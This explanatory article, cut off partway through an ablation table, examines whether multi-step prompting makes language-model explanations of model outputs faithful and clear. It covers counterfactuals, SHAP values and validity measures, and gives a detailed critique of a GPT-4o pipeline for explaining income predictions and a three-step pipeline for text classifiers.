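# Multi-step prompting for faithful and clear explanations of model outputs

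## What makes an explanation of a model's output faithful and clear

In multi-step prompting, a language model explains a model's output through a series of requests, each of which works on the result of the one before. The output may come from another program, such as a bank's credit model, or it may be the language model's own answer to a question. The simpler alternative is a single prompt that asks for the whole explanation at once. In multi-step prompting, also called staged prompting, the language model usually finds the causes of the output first, then ranks them and then puts them into words. Ordinary program code can take over some of these steps. Researchers hope that splitting the task will make explanations truer to the model and easier to read, which are separate aims.

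### One refused loan, two explanations

An invented lender scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 with a machine-learning model and lends to anyone who reaches 50. The model has three inputs: yearly income, outstanding debt and years in the current job. The average applicant scores 60. Ruth earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has spent six years in her job. She scores 25, the lender turns her down, and she asks why. One possible reply is this:

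"We could not offer you a loan because you have not been in your current job long enough. A longer record of steady work would strengthen a future application."

Another is this:

"base 60; income −25; debt −15; job_years +5; f(x) = 25; threshold 50."

The first reply is polite and short, but it is wrong because Ruth's six years in the job raised her score by 5 points. If she waits another three years and changes nothing else, she can expect a second refusal. The figures in the second reply are all correct, but Ruth can't use them because she doesn't know what a base or an f(x) is.

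The first reply is not faithful to the model because it does not name what drove the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argue that confusing the two is dangerous. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, will take the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge.

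Clarity is how easily the intended reader can understand and use an explanation, and the second reply lacks it. Clarity depends on the reader, so the engineer who built the credit model would find the line of figures clear. *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI* (Reiter, 2019) describes an ecology professor who struggled with explanations from a leaf-classifying system because they relied on features he did not normally use to classify leaves.

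Faithfulness to the evidence is another kind of faithfulness, and it is easy to mistake for the first. A language model that writes to Ruth normally can't see how the credit model works. It receives evidence, such as the line of scores above, and a request for a narrative, which is a short text in ordinary language that reports the evidence. The narrative is faithful to the evidence to the extent that it agrees with what the language model received. Suppose a quick approximation had produced inaccurate scores, with debt at −30 and income at −10. A letter giving Ruth's debt as the main reason would match those scores exactly and still misreport the credit model. Agreement with the evidence is much easier to check, because the text and the evidence can be compared directly, but it supports a claim about the credit model only as far as the evidence is sound.

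### Counterfactuals

The evidence usually takes one of two forms. One is a counterfactual, a changed version of an input that makes the model give a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a bank refuses a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The paper defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ruth would get the loan if her income were £45,000, which would raise her score from 25 to 52, or if she paid off the £12,000, which would raise it to 51.

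A counterfactual explanation of a credit model's decision can be checked without looking inside the model, by running the changed application through it and reading the score. For this reason, according to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), counterfactual explanations are always truthful about the underlying model, unlike methods that approximate its decision boundary. This applies only to counterfactuals that someone has run through the model. A language model can also write a counterfactual by guessing, and that counterfactual is only a proposal until the explained model has processed it.

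Ruth has two routes, and it is unclear which one an explanation should give her. Wachter and colleagues treat the smallest change as the ideal, but they add that several counterfactuals will often help more, because their usefulness depends on which variables a person can change. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that a counterfactual states a change that is sufficient but not necessary for a different outcome, whereas the applicant would want the route that is easiest for her. The lender does not know whether Ruth would find it easier to clear a debt or to find a better-paid job.

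### Feature attributions and SHAP

A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it pushed the prediction up or down. The most common method in work on narratives is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. It is based on a rule from game theory that Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes methods of this family as estimating each input's marginal contributions across coalitions of inputs. A marginal contribution is how far the expected score moves when an input joins a group of inputs that are already known. For Ruth, the expected scores might be as follows.

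| Inputs known | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Income | 40 |
| Debt | 50 |
| Income and debt | 20 |
| Years in job, added to any row above | 5 points more |

Adding income before debt lowers the score by 20 points (60 to 40), and adding it after debt lowers the score by 30 (50 to 20). Each happens in half of the possible orders, so the SHAP value of income is −25. Debt lowers the score by 10 or 20 points, for an average of 15. Years in the job add 5 in any order. The three values sum to −35, the difference between the average applicant's 60 and Ruth's 25.

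A minus sign means that an input lowered the score, and the size of the number shows how strongly. A narrative can get the rank, sign or value of an input wrong. The list also has limits. Low income and high debt together lower Ruth's score by 40 points, although alone they would lower it by 20 and 10. SHAP splits the extra 10 points equally, giving −25 for income and −15 for debt, so a reader of the list cannot tell that each makes the other's effect worse. The −25 also doesn't predict how much a pay rise would raise her score, because it compares her with the average applicant, not with herself on a better salary. The same arithmetic applies to a model that classifies text, where the inputs are words or pieces of words.

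### Validity, and what it cannot show

Researchers usually grade counterfactuals proposed by a language model by their validity, the share that produce the intended change in the output of the model being explained. If a language model proposes one changed application for each of 200 refused applicants and the credit model accepts 160 of them, validity is 80%. Some papers call this figure the flip rate, and others call it faithfulness, which can cause confusion.

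However, a complete rewrite of the input also changes the output. If we replace Ruth's application with one from a debt-free surgeon earning £150,000, the model will approve it. Doing this for every applicant would bring validity to 100% without explaining any of the refusals. Similarly, if we swap a hostile film review for an admiring one, a sentiment classifier will change its label.

A measure of validity therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how much the input has changed. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (Fredes and Vitrià, 2024) explains that DiCE, a widely used program for generating counterfactuals, searches for examples that are valid, close to the original and diverse, then tries to reduce the number of changed features. These aims compete, because a method with less freedom to alter the input will flip fewer outputs. *Interpretable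 Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) reports that counterfactuals generated for credit scoring often alter many features, which also makes them harder to understand.

A small, valid change may not involve the factor that weighed most in the decision. Clearing the debt would get Ruth her loan, but income weighed more heavily in the refusal. A valid counterfactual may also be useless in practice. Fredes and Vitrià give the example of advising someone to take a job they aren't qualified for.

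### How people explain things to one another

We still need to decide which facts belong in a letter to Ruth. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, looked for an answer in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, drawing on a survey of more than 250 publications. He reports that people ask why an event happened instead of some other event they had in mind. In his hypothetical example, a user asks a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle. The answer is that the animal has eight legs, while a beetle has six. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings in Miller's table, but the answer leaves these out because the number of legs is enough to answer the user's question.

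The right answer can depend on which case the person is comparing with. If Ruth asks why the lender refused her when it accepts the average applicant, the main reason is her income. If she asks why it refused her but accepted her brother, who earns the same, has been in his job as long and owes nothing, the reason is her debt, even though debt ranks second in the SHAP list. A program that always picks the feature with the largest score would wrongly cite her income. Contrast also makes explaining easier because, as Miller and colleagues (2017) write in *Explainable AI*, drawing on the philosopher Peter Lipton, one needs to understand only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event. A counterfactual explanation already includes a contrast between the actual outcome and a different one.

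Miller's second finding is that people rarely expect the complete cause of anything. They select one or two causes from a great many, with biases that psychologists have described at length. He also finds that people fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes. Citing causes persuades better than citing probabilities. Miller therefore treats explaining as two processes, the first being to identify causes and select among them, and the second to convey the selection to another person, usually in conversation.

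Selecting which inputs to mention can make an explanation clearer but less faithful. Reiter gives the example of a calculator that estimates that a man called John has a 6% chance of developing lung cancer within six years. The most accurate explanation lists every input: his sex, race, age of 67, education, fifty years of smoking a pack a day, and lack of family history. Reiter thinks people will better understand a single sentence saying that John may develop the disease because he has smoked for so long, even though it does not run in his family. He concedes that the calculator does not work this way, since it does not sort its inputs into good and bad ones. The gain in clarity is probably worth the small loss in faithfulness for most readers.

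Only readers can judge whether a text is clear. Researchers ask them to rate it or, better, give them a task and see whether the explanation helps. Sun notes that such studies take time and money and often cover only a small share of the texts, so researchers often use length, readability formulas and similar text measures instead.

Readers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, they would not need the explanation if they understood the model. Users performing better with an explanation does not prove it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

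### Content, order and wording

Long before language models, engineers divided text generation into stages when they built programs to turn data into weather reports or business letters. Reiter and Dale name the basic tasks in *Building applied natural language generation systems*, and *Natural Language Generation* (2025), a recent overview, defines each one. Content determination means deciding what information to communicate, and document structuring means deciding how to group and order it. Several smaller tasks then deal with the wording: choosing words and constructions, choosing how to refer to people and things, and spreading the information over sentences. The final task, realisation, produces grammatical text. In *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017), Gatt and Krahmer summarise the middle of this process as deciding first what to say and then how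 to say it.

For Ruth, the content step would keep income and debt and drop the years in her job, the ordering step would put income first, and the wording step would produce something like "Your income is low for the amount you already owe."

In these older systems, the wording step made a text more fluent without changing its information content, which matters a great deal for explanations. Reiter (1996), in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, gives the example of a program that joins two facts about a patient, high blood pressure and low blood sugar, into one sentence. The same division into stages is easy to use with language models, but they don't guarantee that the wording step preserves the content. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn that when a language model puts correct evidence into words, it may over-interpret it, leave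 parts out or invent causal claims, and they call for a verification step in any system of this sort.

### Why stages might help, and why they might harm

Fredes and Vitrià split their task because language models have trouble with problems that require planning and several steps of reasoning, and they hoped that smaller tasks would let the model identify the causes correctly. Each smaller task also produces a result that people can inspect. In one step, the language model writes a short program that counts how many counterfactuals contain each proposed cause, so the count comes from running code rather than from the model's own estimate. With a single prompt, the model identifies the causes and words the explanation all at once, which makes it hard to trace a wrong cause or a clumsy sentence to its source.

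Engineers had similar reasons thirty years ago for building text-generation systems as a sequence of modules. Reiter (1994), in *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?*, examined five systems built on very different linguistic theories. All five passed information in one direction from module to module, even though theorists had argued against this design and hardly anyone had argued for it. Reiter attributed this to the labour of building and debugging. A one-way sequence of N modules has N−1 connections, or 4 for five modules, while a system in which every module exchanges information with every other has N(N−1), or 20.

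The saving comes from omitting feedback, so a later step cannot send a mistake back to an earlier one. If the first prompt wrongly lists Ruth's time in her job as a cause of the refusal, the second will still rank it and the third will still put it into good English. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and no step repairs an earlier one, all three are right only about 73% of the time. A single prompt that is right 80% of the time would do better. Reiter thought this drawback tolerable for the systems he surveyed, where a typical error was a French pronoun that might be ambiguous, but a wrong cause in a letter about a loan is more serious.

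Prompting in stages can also make a wrong explanation look better than it is. A ranked list of causes, each with a piece of advice, looks carefully analyzed whether or not the first cause is correct. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the prediction was incorrect. A staged method that improves the layout without correcting the causes could raise ratings and mislead more readers.

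### Explaining another model and explaining oneself

So far the explained model has been a separate program. This makes explanations easier to check, because anyone with access can run as many changed applications through the program as they like, and questioning the language model doesn't affect the program's decisions. Checking is harder when a language model explains its own output. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that such a model has no access to the process that generated its answer and produces the explanation by the same means as the answer. They add that asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision, since researchers have seen accuracy shift when they asked for one.

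For self-explanations, it also matters whether the stages run after the output or produce it. Sun describes both orders. In the first, the model produces an answer from the input, then an explanation from the input and the answer. Later steps can't change the answer, so they can only describe it well or badly. In the second, the model writes its reasoning first, then produces the answer from the input and the reasoning. The reasoning may then be one of the causes of the answer, and researchers test for this by cutting it short or corrupting it to see whether the answer changes. But the model might have given the same answer anyway and written plausible reasoning to justify it.

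This second order makes the two methods harder to compare, because a staged prompt that produces the answer may give a different one from the single prompt, and the methods would then be explaining different outputs.

### What a fair comparison needs

Testing whether stages improve an explanation requires keeping nearly everything else the same. The staged method and the single prompt must receive the same evidence and use the same language model. If the staged method receives five tested counterfactuals and the single prompt receives only the application, any difference may be due to the counterfactuals, which could also have been included in the single prompt. If the methods use different language models, the comparison may only show that one model is stronger than the other.

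The multi-step and single-prompt methods should also generate similar amounts of text. A method with five steps may write five times as much before its final paragraph, and a language model can use that extra text to work things out. To match this, the single prompt can ask the model to reason at length before it explains, or to write five explanations and pick one. Herrewijnen and colleagues stress that the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, so a small difference from a single run is weak evidence.

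The trickiest requirement is that the measure of faithfulness must be separate from the feedback the method uses. If a checking program flags errors in a draft and the language model revises until the draft passes, a count of errors by that same program will look good. That count shows that the revision loop works, but testing whether the text has become more faithful in any other sense requires a measure that the loop never used. Sun trained models to do better on one measure of faithfulness, and the gains did not consistently carry over to others.

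An independent measure may itself be weak. One common family of measures removes parts of the input. If the words that an explanation names really mattered, the output should change when they are removed and stay the same when only they remain. Sun cautions that the shortened input may be unlike anything the model normally handles. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested seven measures for written explanations. They edited a language model so that one version has Berlin as the capital of France and another has London. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only to the first, and a sound measure should score it higher for that version. Across four tasks, all seven measures often did no better than chance. The main experiments used two fairly small models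 and explanations constructed for the purpose, so the result may not hold everywhere, but it is a good reason to distrust a claim of improved faithfulness that rests on one number.

When a staged method does perform better under these conditions, researchers can find out which stage caused the gain by running an ablation, an experiment that removes one stage and leaves the others in place.

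## Listing, counting and wording the causes found in counterfactuals

A set of counterfactuals offers a person more choice than a single one but takes more skill to interpret. Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) note in *Show Me How* that counterfactual explanations are often ambiguous and impractical for people who know little about AI. In 2024, Fredes and Vitrià proposed a pipeline that condenses a set of counterfactuals into a page of advice. DiCE generates the set. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then lists the causes it finds in it, writes Python code that counts how many counterfactuals fit each cause, and turns the ranked list into advice.

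### Five counterfactuals for one worker

The paper's worked example comes from the Adult dataset, a public collection of records about people's work, schooling and family circumstances. A classifier predicts from each record whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The example is a married, white, 41-year-old man who has only a school education and works 30 hours a week in a blue-collar, private-sector job. The classifier predicts that he earns less than $50,000.

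DiCE treats the search for counterfactuals as an optimisation problem. Given the original record, it looks for the set of candidates that minimises this sum:

average class penalty + λ₁ × average distance from the original − λ₂ × diversity

The class penalty falls to zero once the classifier puts a candidate firmly in the wanted class. For a category such as occupation, the distance is 1 if the value changed and 0 otherwise. For a number such as age, it is the size of the change divided by a measure of how much that number varies in the training data. Diversity is the determinant of a matrix of similarities, where two candidates at distance d from each other have similarity 1/(1 + d). With only two candidates, this is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², so identical candidates score 0 and candidates at distance 1 score 0.75. The master's thesis behind the paper, *LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples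 to Final Users* (Fredes Cáceres, 2024), sets λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1, the values that DiCE's developers chose.

This sum does not distinguish changes a person can make from those they can't, and a new gender adds exactly as much to it as a new occupation. DiCE lets users freeze features such as race, but Fredes and Vitrià allowed every feature to vary in their experiments. For the 41-year-old, the search produced five records that the classifier labels as above $50,000. The right-hand column shows GPT-4o's later interpretation of each.

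| Changes from the man's own record | Cause that GPT-4o drew from it |
|---|---|
| Professional-school degree; hours cut from 30 to 16 | Higher education |
| Divorced; professional occupation | Divorce, and separately a professional occupation |
| Bachelor's degree; hours cut from 30 to 19 | Higher education |
| Self-employed; female | Self-employment |
| Doctorate | Higher education |

### From the list of causes to the advice

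The first prompt contains the man's record, the five counterfactuals and a request for the most important rules they support. GPT-4o answered with four causes of a higher income (higher education, divorce, self-employment and a professional occupation) and added that weekly hours seemed less influential.

The claim about education is sound, because three of the five records have a higher level of schooling and in the one with the doctorate nothing else changed. GPT-4o was wrong about divorce. It wrote that the divorced man's income is higher even with the same schooling and occupation, but his occupation had changed from blue-collar to professional. It also wrote that the professional occupation raised income with marital status unchanged, though marital status had changed too. Both claims come from this one counterfactual, so we can't tell from it whether the prediction would change with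 divorce alone, with the new occupation alone, or only with both.

GPT-4o also left something out. The self-employed person in the fourth row is a woman, and none of the listed causes mentions gender.

In response to the next prompt, the language model writes Python code that counts how many counterfactuals are consistent with each rule. This technique, called program-aided prompting, is used here to check the list outside the language model and to rank its entries. The code returned 3 for higher education and 1 each for divorce, self-employment and a professional occupation. It did not count the remark about hours.

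The last prompt contains the man's record, the counterfactuals, the causes, the counts and a description of the dataset. It asks for a plain explanation that is as clear as possible and calls the user to action, and it tells GPT-4o to treat causes as more important when more counterfactuals fit them. The resulting explanation is a list under headings that advises the man to pursue higher education, look for a professional occupation and consider self-employment. Under marital status, it tells him that divorced people have higher incomes "even with the same education and occupation", but adds that changing his marital status is not a practical recommendation.

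So GPT-4o repeated the false claim in the final text, even though the last prompt still contained the table that disproves it. It also added a new error, that working more hours can help, although the only counterfactuals that changed the man's hours cut them, by about a third and by about half. And the text presents the whole list as what "data shows" about individuals, but the divorced professional is a record that DiCE constructed to change the classifier's output. The man can learn from it how the classifier would treat a changed record, but not what raises people's pay.

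### Why counting did not reveal the faults

The only line of code that checks divorce counts the counterfactuals whose marital status is "Divorced", and it correctly finds one. The claim is wrong in saying that the occupation stayed the same, but no line checks occupation and marital status together. The program loads the man's original record but never compares anything with it.

GPT-4o's omission of gender is a different problem. The program counts only the causes on GPT-4o's list, so it misses any that GPT-4o overlooked. This omission is unfortunate because Fredes Cáceres argues for counterfactuals partly because they can expose bias, by showing how a model's output varies with age, gender or race. Gender changed in one of the five records that reversed the prediction, but the explanation would not tell the man this. It is unknown whether gender contributed, because the same record also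 changed his employment to self-employment.

The ranking is also weaker than it looks, because divorce, self-employment and a professional occupation tie at 1, and two of those counts come from the same record. Fredes and Vitrià concede that a cause may appear in every counterfactual without being essential, but they take a high count as a sign of relevance, which is reasonable up to a point. But the count also depends on the generator. DiCE's objective rewards candidates that differ from one another, so a feature that could reverse the prediction in many ways may appear only once.

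A fixed program would have avoided both faults without a language model. It would compare each counterfactual with the original, column by column, and count 3 changes to education, 2 to hours, and 1 each to marital status, occupation, self-employment and gender. It would also show which changes occurred in the same counterfactual. To separate the effect of divorce from that of the new occupation, someone could then run two more records through the classifier, each with only one of those changes.

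### Rebuilding a counterfactual from the explanation

Fredes and Vitrià tested the explanations with GPT-4o itself rather than with human readers. In a new prompt, they gave it the person's original record, the explanation, and the dataset's columns with their possible values, but not the counterfactuals. They then asked it to write a record that would be in the positive class. An explanation passes if the classifier puts the new record in that class, and validity is the share of explanations that pass. They reasoned that GPT-4o can write such a record in this closed-loop test only if the explanation kept the important information.

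For the 41-year-old, GPT-4o wrote a record for a self-employed professional with a bachelor's degree who was still married, male and working 30 hours a week. The record passed the test even though the explanation contained a false statement about divorce, because GPT-4o didn't use that statement. The record also changed three features at once, although a doctorate alone had been enough, and the test sets no limit on how much may change. An explanation can therefore pass if it contains one workable way to change the prediction, even if its other statements are false.

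Fredes and Vitrià then prompt GPT-4o to write code that checks which of the listed causes the new record follows. They treat the result as a rough sign of quality, reasoning that people prefer explanations with a few main causes. In the worked example, the code counted four of the five causes. One of the four was the remark about hours, which it counted because the man in the new record worked fewer than 40 hours a week, even though he worked 30 hours in both the original and new records. A comment in the code describes the 40-hour limit as an assumption.

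For the main experiment, the pair trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and picked 100 people it predicted to earn less than $50,000. They used sets of one, three or five counterfactuals. They also compared zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked example, with one-shot prompts, which contain one. Both versions go through every stage of the pipeline, so even the zero-shot results come from several prompts.

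| Version | Counterfactuals | Validity | Causes listed, on average | Causes used | Top-ranked cause used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1 | 86% | 2.02 | 85% | 92% |
| Zero-shot | 3 | 84% | 3.18 | 64% | 74% |
| Zero-shot | 5 | 93% | 4.31 | 75% | 95% |
| One-shot | 1 | 75% | 2.98 | 78% | 91% |
| One-shot | 3 | 73% | 3.18 | 73% | 82% |
| One-shot | 5 | 79% | 3.71 | 77% | 90% |
| Three explanations merged | 5 for each | 72% | 9.61 | 44% | 70% |

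Fredes and Vitrià conclude that validity improves with larger sets. Five counterfactuals gave the best figure with both kinds of prompt, but three gave the worst. The zero-shot rise from 86% to 93% is a difference of seven people in a hundred, which could easily be chance. The 14-point gap between zero-shot and one-shot prompts at five counterfactuals is harder to attribute to chance, and nobody has explained it. Fredes Cáceres reports that the worked example gave better control over format and phrasing. The one-shot explanations may have been neater but less useful to GPT-4o, though only readers could judge whether they were clearer.

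In the rows with one counterfactual, every cause has a count of 1 or 0, so the counting step has almost nothing to rank. Even so, the zero-shot version reached 86% validity and used the top cause 92% of the time, compared with 93% and 95% with five counterfactuals. Any benefit from ranking by count must therefore be small or lie in something these figures do not measure. Running the five-counterfactual version without the counting step would have been a proper ablation and would have taken little extra work.

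Between 10% and 27% of the records that GPT-4o wrote already existed in the Adult dataset, and the share was highest in the zero-shot version with five counterfactuals. The dataset has been public since 1996, so GPT-4o may have reproduced records from its training data. The two researchers think coincidence is also possible, because the features that usually change, such as education and occupation, have few possible values.

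### Merging three explanations

DiCE starts from random candidates and GPT-4o's answers vary, so a second run can give the same person different reasons. Fredes and Vitrià tried to use this variation. They ran the pipeline three times for each person, twice with zero-shot prompts and once with a one-shot prompt, each time from a different set of five counterfactuals. They then prompted GPT-4o to combine the three lists of causes, sets of counts and explanations into one text.

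They call this Tree of Thought, after a method in which a language model explores several lines of reasoning, assesses its progress and can go back to an earlier point. Their version keeps the branches but does not search or backtrack. The merging prompt contains only GPT-4o's earlier summaries, without the person's record or any of the fifteen counterfactuals, so the model had no way to check a doubtful claim at that stage.

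The average list grew to 9.61 causes, and the records that GPT-4o wrote from the merged explanations followed 44% of them. Because the lists were longer, that share comes to roughly 4.2 causes per record, compared with about 3.2 for the zero-shot version with five counterfactuals. Although GPT-4o applied more causes, the records reversed the prediction less often, and validity fell to 72%, the lowest of the seven versions.

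Fredes Cáceres's merged list for the 41-year-old suggests how this can happen. Marital status appears twice among its nine entries, once as a change to "separated" with a count of 1 and once as a factor of minor influence with a count of 5, the same count as higher education. Working more than 30 hours is now a cause, supported by two counterfactuals, although the earlier set had included cuts to 16 and 19. The list also includes "race other than white". This longer list would make it harder for a person to know which reasons to believe. *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also uses several drafts but has a second model refine them.

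### The missing comparisons

Fredes and Vitrià did not compare their staged pipeline with a single prompt that gave GPT-4o the same record and five counterfactuals and asked for the finished advice. Their 93% on the closed-loop test therefore shows that the pipeline can produce explanations that pass, but not whether the stages contributed to that result.

The thesis includes one test of more elaborate prompting. Fredes Cáceres asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to classify 300 hotel reviews as positive, neutral or negative. He then added refinements one at a time: an instruction to act as an expert hotelier, a request to reason step by step, three worked examples, and a majority vote over three runs. Accuracy rose from 56% to 68%, which he took as encouragement to use more complex prompts in the pipeline. But the test involved classifying reviews rather than explaining decisions, and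 in the pipeline itself, validity was lower with the added example.

There is also no condition without an explanation, which may be the more serious gap. GPT-4o very likely learned in training that graduates and professionals tend to earn more, so it might have produced the same self-employed professional with a bachelor's degree from only the man's record and the list of possible values. The explanations clearly had some influence, because validity ranged from 72% to 93% while the prompt for the new record stayed the same. But that range doesn't show whether good explanations helped GPT-4o or poorer ones made it do worse than it would have unaided.

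Neither publication had people read the explanations. Fredes Cáceres describes a study, under way in June 2024, in which people who were actually seeking a loan would see decisions from German Credit, another public dataset. Each participant would get some explanations as a table of counterfactuals and others as text, then answer comprehension questions and rate their satisfaction and mental workload. The workshop paper from that August gave no results from the study and still listed human evaluation as future work. The study could have shown whether text is clearer than a table, but not whether the stages make the text clearer, because it had no text from a single prompt for comparison.

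### Later work on the same problem

Later papers have extended the idea or approached the same problem differently, but none of those below reran the 2024 pipeline to compare it with a single prompt. Giorgi, Campagnano and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models*, call the work of Fredes and Vitrià pioneering but object that it covers one well-known dataset and relies on a proprietary model, which makes it hard to replicate. Their classifiers label the nodes of a network, and a counterfactual removes links or changes a node's features. They replace the stages with a single prompt, in which they show an open model the network before and after the change and ask it to fill in a form and write an explanation together. The models they use range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

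The form lists facts such as the node in question, its new class and its new neighbours, and a program can mark each entry right or wrong. This directly checks faithfulness to the evidence, and would probably have caught a false claim that an occupation stayed the same. But it checks only the form, and a model could fill that in correctly and still make mistakes in the prose beside it. Giorgi and colleagues also had people judge explanations, but only ones that had scored full marks on at least five of six measures.

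Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, withheld film titles from the language model that summarised their counterfactuals, so that it could not fall back on prior knowledge of particular films. Each counterfactual is a list of films to delete from a viewer's history so that the top recommendation drops out of the first five. The lists average 10 to 21 films, depending on the method that generates them. The model summarises each list in a single call, using only the films' genres and release years.

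Their scoring also corrects a weakness in counting. They measure how well the summary fits the deleted films and subtract how well it fits the rest of the viewer's history. A summary that fits both equally well scores zero, because it doesn't explain why those films mattered. One summary, "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s", fitted 25% of the deleted films and 45% of the others, so it scored −0.20. The same subtraction would have removed the credit for working under 40 hours, which was true of both the man's original record and the new one.

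Before any special training, the summaries in this study fitted 29% to 43% of the deleted films, only 7 to 18 points more than the share of remaining films they fitted. Training the models on pairs of better and worse summaries usually helped, but sometimes had drawbacks. In one combination of model and generator, it mostly made the summaries broader. The share of deleted films they fitted rose from 32% to 52%, but the margin over the remaining films rose only from 11 to 13 points, and the score for linguistic quality fell from 0.86 to 0.59.

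*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) comes closest to providing the missing controls. It tests how 20 language models explain refusals under seven rule systems, including US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family is refused public housing because it has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, either of which is enough for a refusal. A model's explanation mentions only the assets. The explanation is true, but the family could bring its assets under the limit, apply again and be refused because of the home.

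Arunkumar V counts an explanation as giving recourse if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision. This standard is generous, much like that of the closed-loop test, because the explanation need not say which change. He therefore also tested three small models more strictly, applying exactly the changes their explanations proposed. When a single prompt asked these models what the person should change, 25% to 34% of the explanations gave recourse, but the advice worked as written in only 17% to 21%. The validity figures from the 2024 test probably also overstate how often a person who followed one recommendation would succeed, because GPT-4o could pick and combine pieces of advice.

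He also measured what a model can do from general knowledge. When the prompt included the rules, Gemma-4-31B gave recourse in 97% of refusals that had several reasons. Without the rules it did so in 58%, though in only 15% on public housing. The 58% gives some idea of how high the score might be in a condition with no explanation. GPT-4o's unaided score on Adult could well be higher, because Adult is a famous dataset about a familiar subject.

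In the same study, adding one sentence to the single prompt, asking for every rule behind the refusal, raised recourse by 14 to 61 points in the 14 open models that had started below 90%. Anyone comparing the staged pipeline with a single prompt would need to write the single prompt with that much care. The three small models did best, at 95% on average, when a program worked out every reason directly from the rules and the model only put the reasons into words.

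## A three-step pipeline for explaining text classifiers

DiCE finds counterfactuals by changing values in the columns of a table, which a text such as a film review doesn't have. A program can delete or swap words in the text instead, but Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2024) note in *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box* that this can produce unrealistic text. In *LLMs as Counterfactual Explanation Modules*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the counterfactual in three steps. They also tried a single prompt, which Fredes and Vitrià did not. They later presented the work at a workshop as *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers*.

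### The three prompts

One of their examples is a pair of sentences: "A goofy looking woman is singing on stage. A woman is singing." The classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It correctly answered that the first implies the second (the label is "entailment"). GPT-3.5 then received these prompts:

1. **Features.** The prompt contains the task, the text and the classifier's label. It asks why the classifier chose that label and tells the model to list only the latent features that caused it, such as "tone" or "ambiguity in text".
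2. **Words.** For each feature on the list, a further prompt asks which words in the text are associated with it.
3. **Edit.** The last prompt asks for a counterfactual explanation that changes only a minimal set of the listed words, and it defines the term.

GPT-3.5 changed the first sentence to "A serious looking man is dancing on stage" and left the second unchanged. The classifier's label changed to contradiction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues print only the original and edited text, so readers can't tell which features and words GPT-3.5 listed for this pair.

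In machine learning, "latent" usually describes the numbers a model uses to represent a text internally. In this pipeline, latent features are ordinary words for broad qualities of the text, which the language model names without access to the classifier's internals. Most of the language models handled the term poorly until the researchers added the two examples to the prompt.

The single prompt contains the same text and label, and an instruction to make minimal changes that would switch the label to a specified one. GPT-3.5 added "not" to the second sentence, and the label again changed to contradiction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prefer the pipeline's version because its edits are more varied. But that version makes three substitutions, and a reader can't tell which of them changed the label, though "goofy" probably had no effect.

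### Datasets and measures

The researchers used three versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, as classifiers, each trained for one dataset. IMDB contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. AG News contains news articles on four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. SNLI contains sentence pairs like the one above, with three labels. The workshop paper compares text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The preprint also covers two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Each of these models received 500 test texts from each dataset, except GPT-4, which received 250.

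The main measure is the label flip score, also called validity, which counts a change to any new label. Two other measures show how much the new text differs from the original. Semantic similarity is the inner product of the lists of numbers that the Universal Sentence Encoder produces for the two texts, and it is higher when their meanings are closer. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Adding "not" to the example gives a distance of about 0.06, while the pipeline's three substitutions give about 0.18.

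### The ablation on film reviews

The workshop paper's ablation removes the steps one at a time. Both columns show the label flip score on IMDB and differ only in the language model.

| Prompts used | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, words, edit | 97.2 | 86.42 |
| Words, edit | 95.78 | 78.52 |
| Single prompt | 95.39 | 59.19 |

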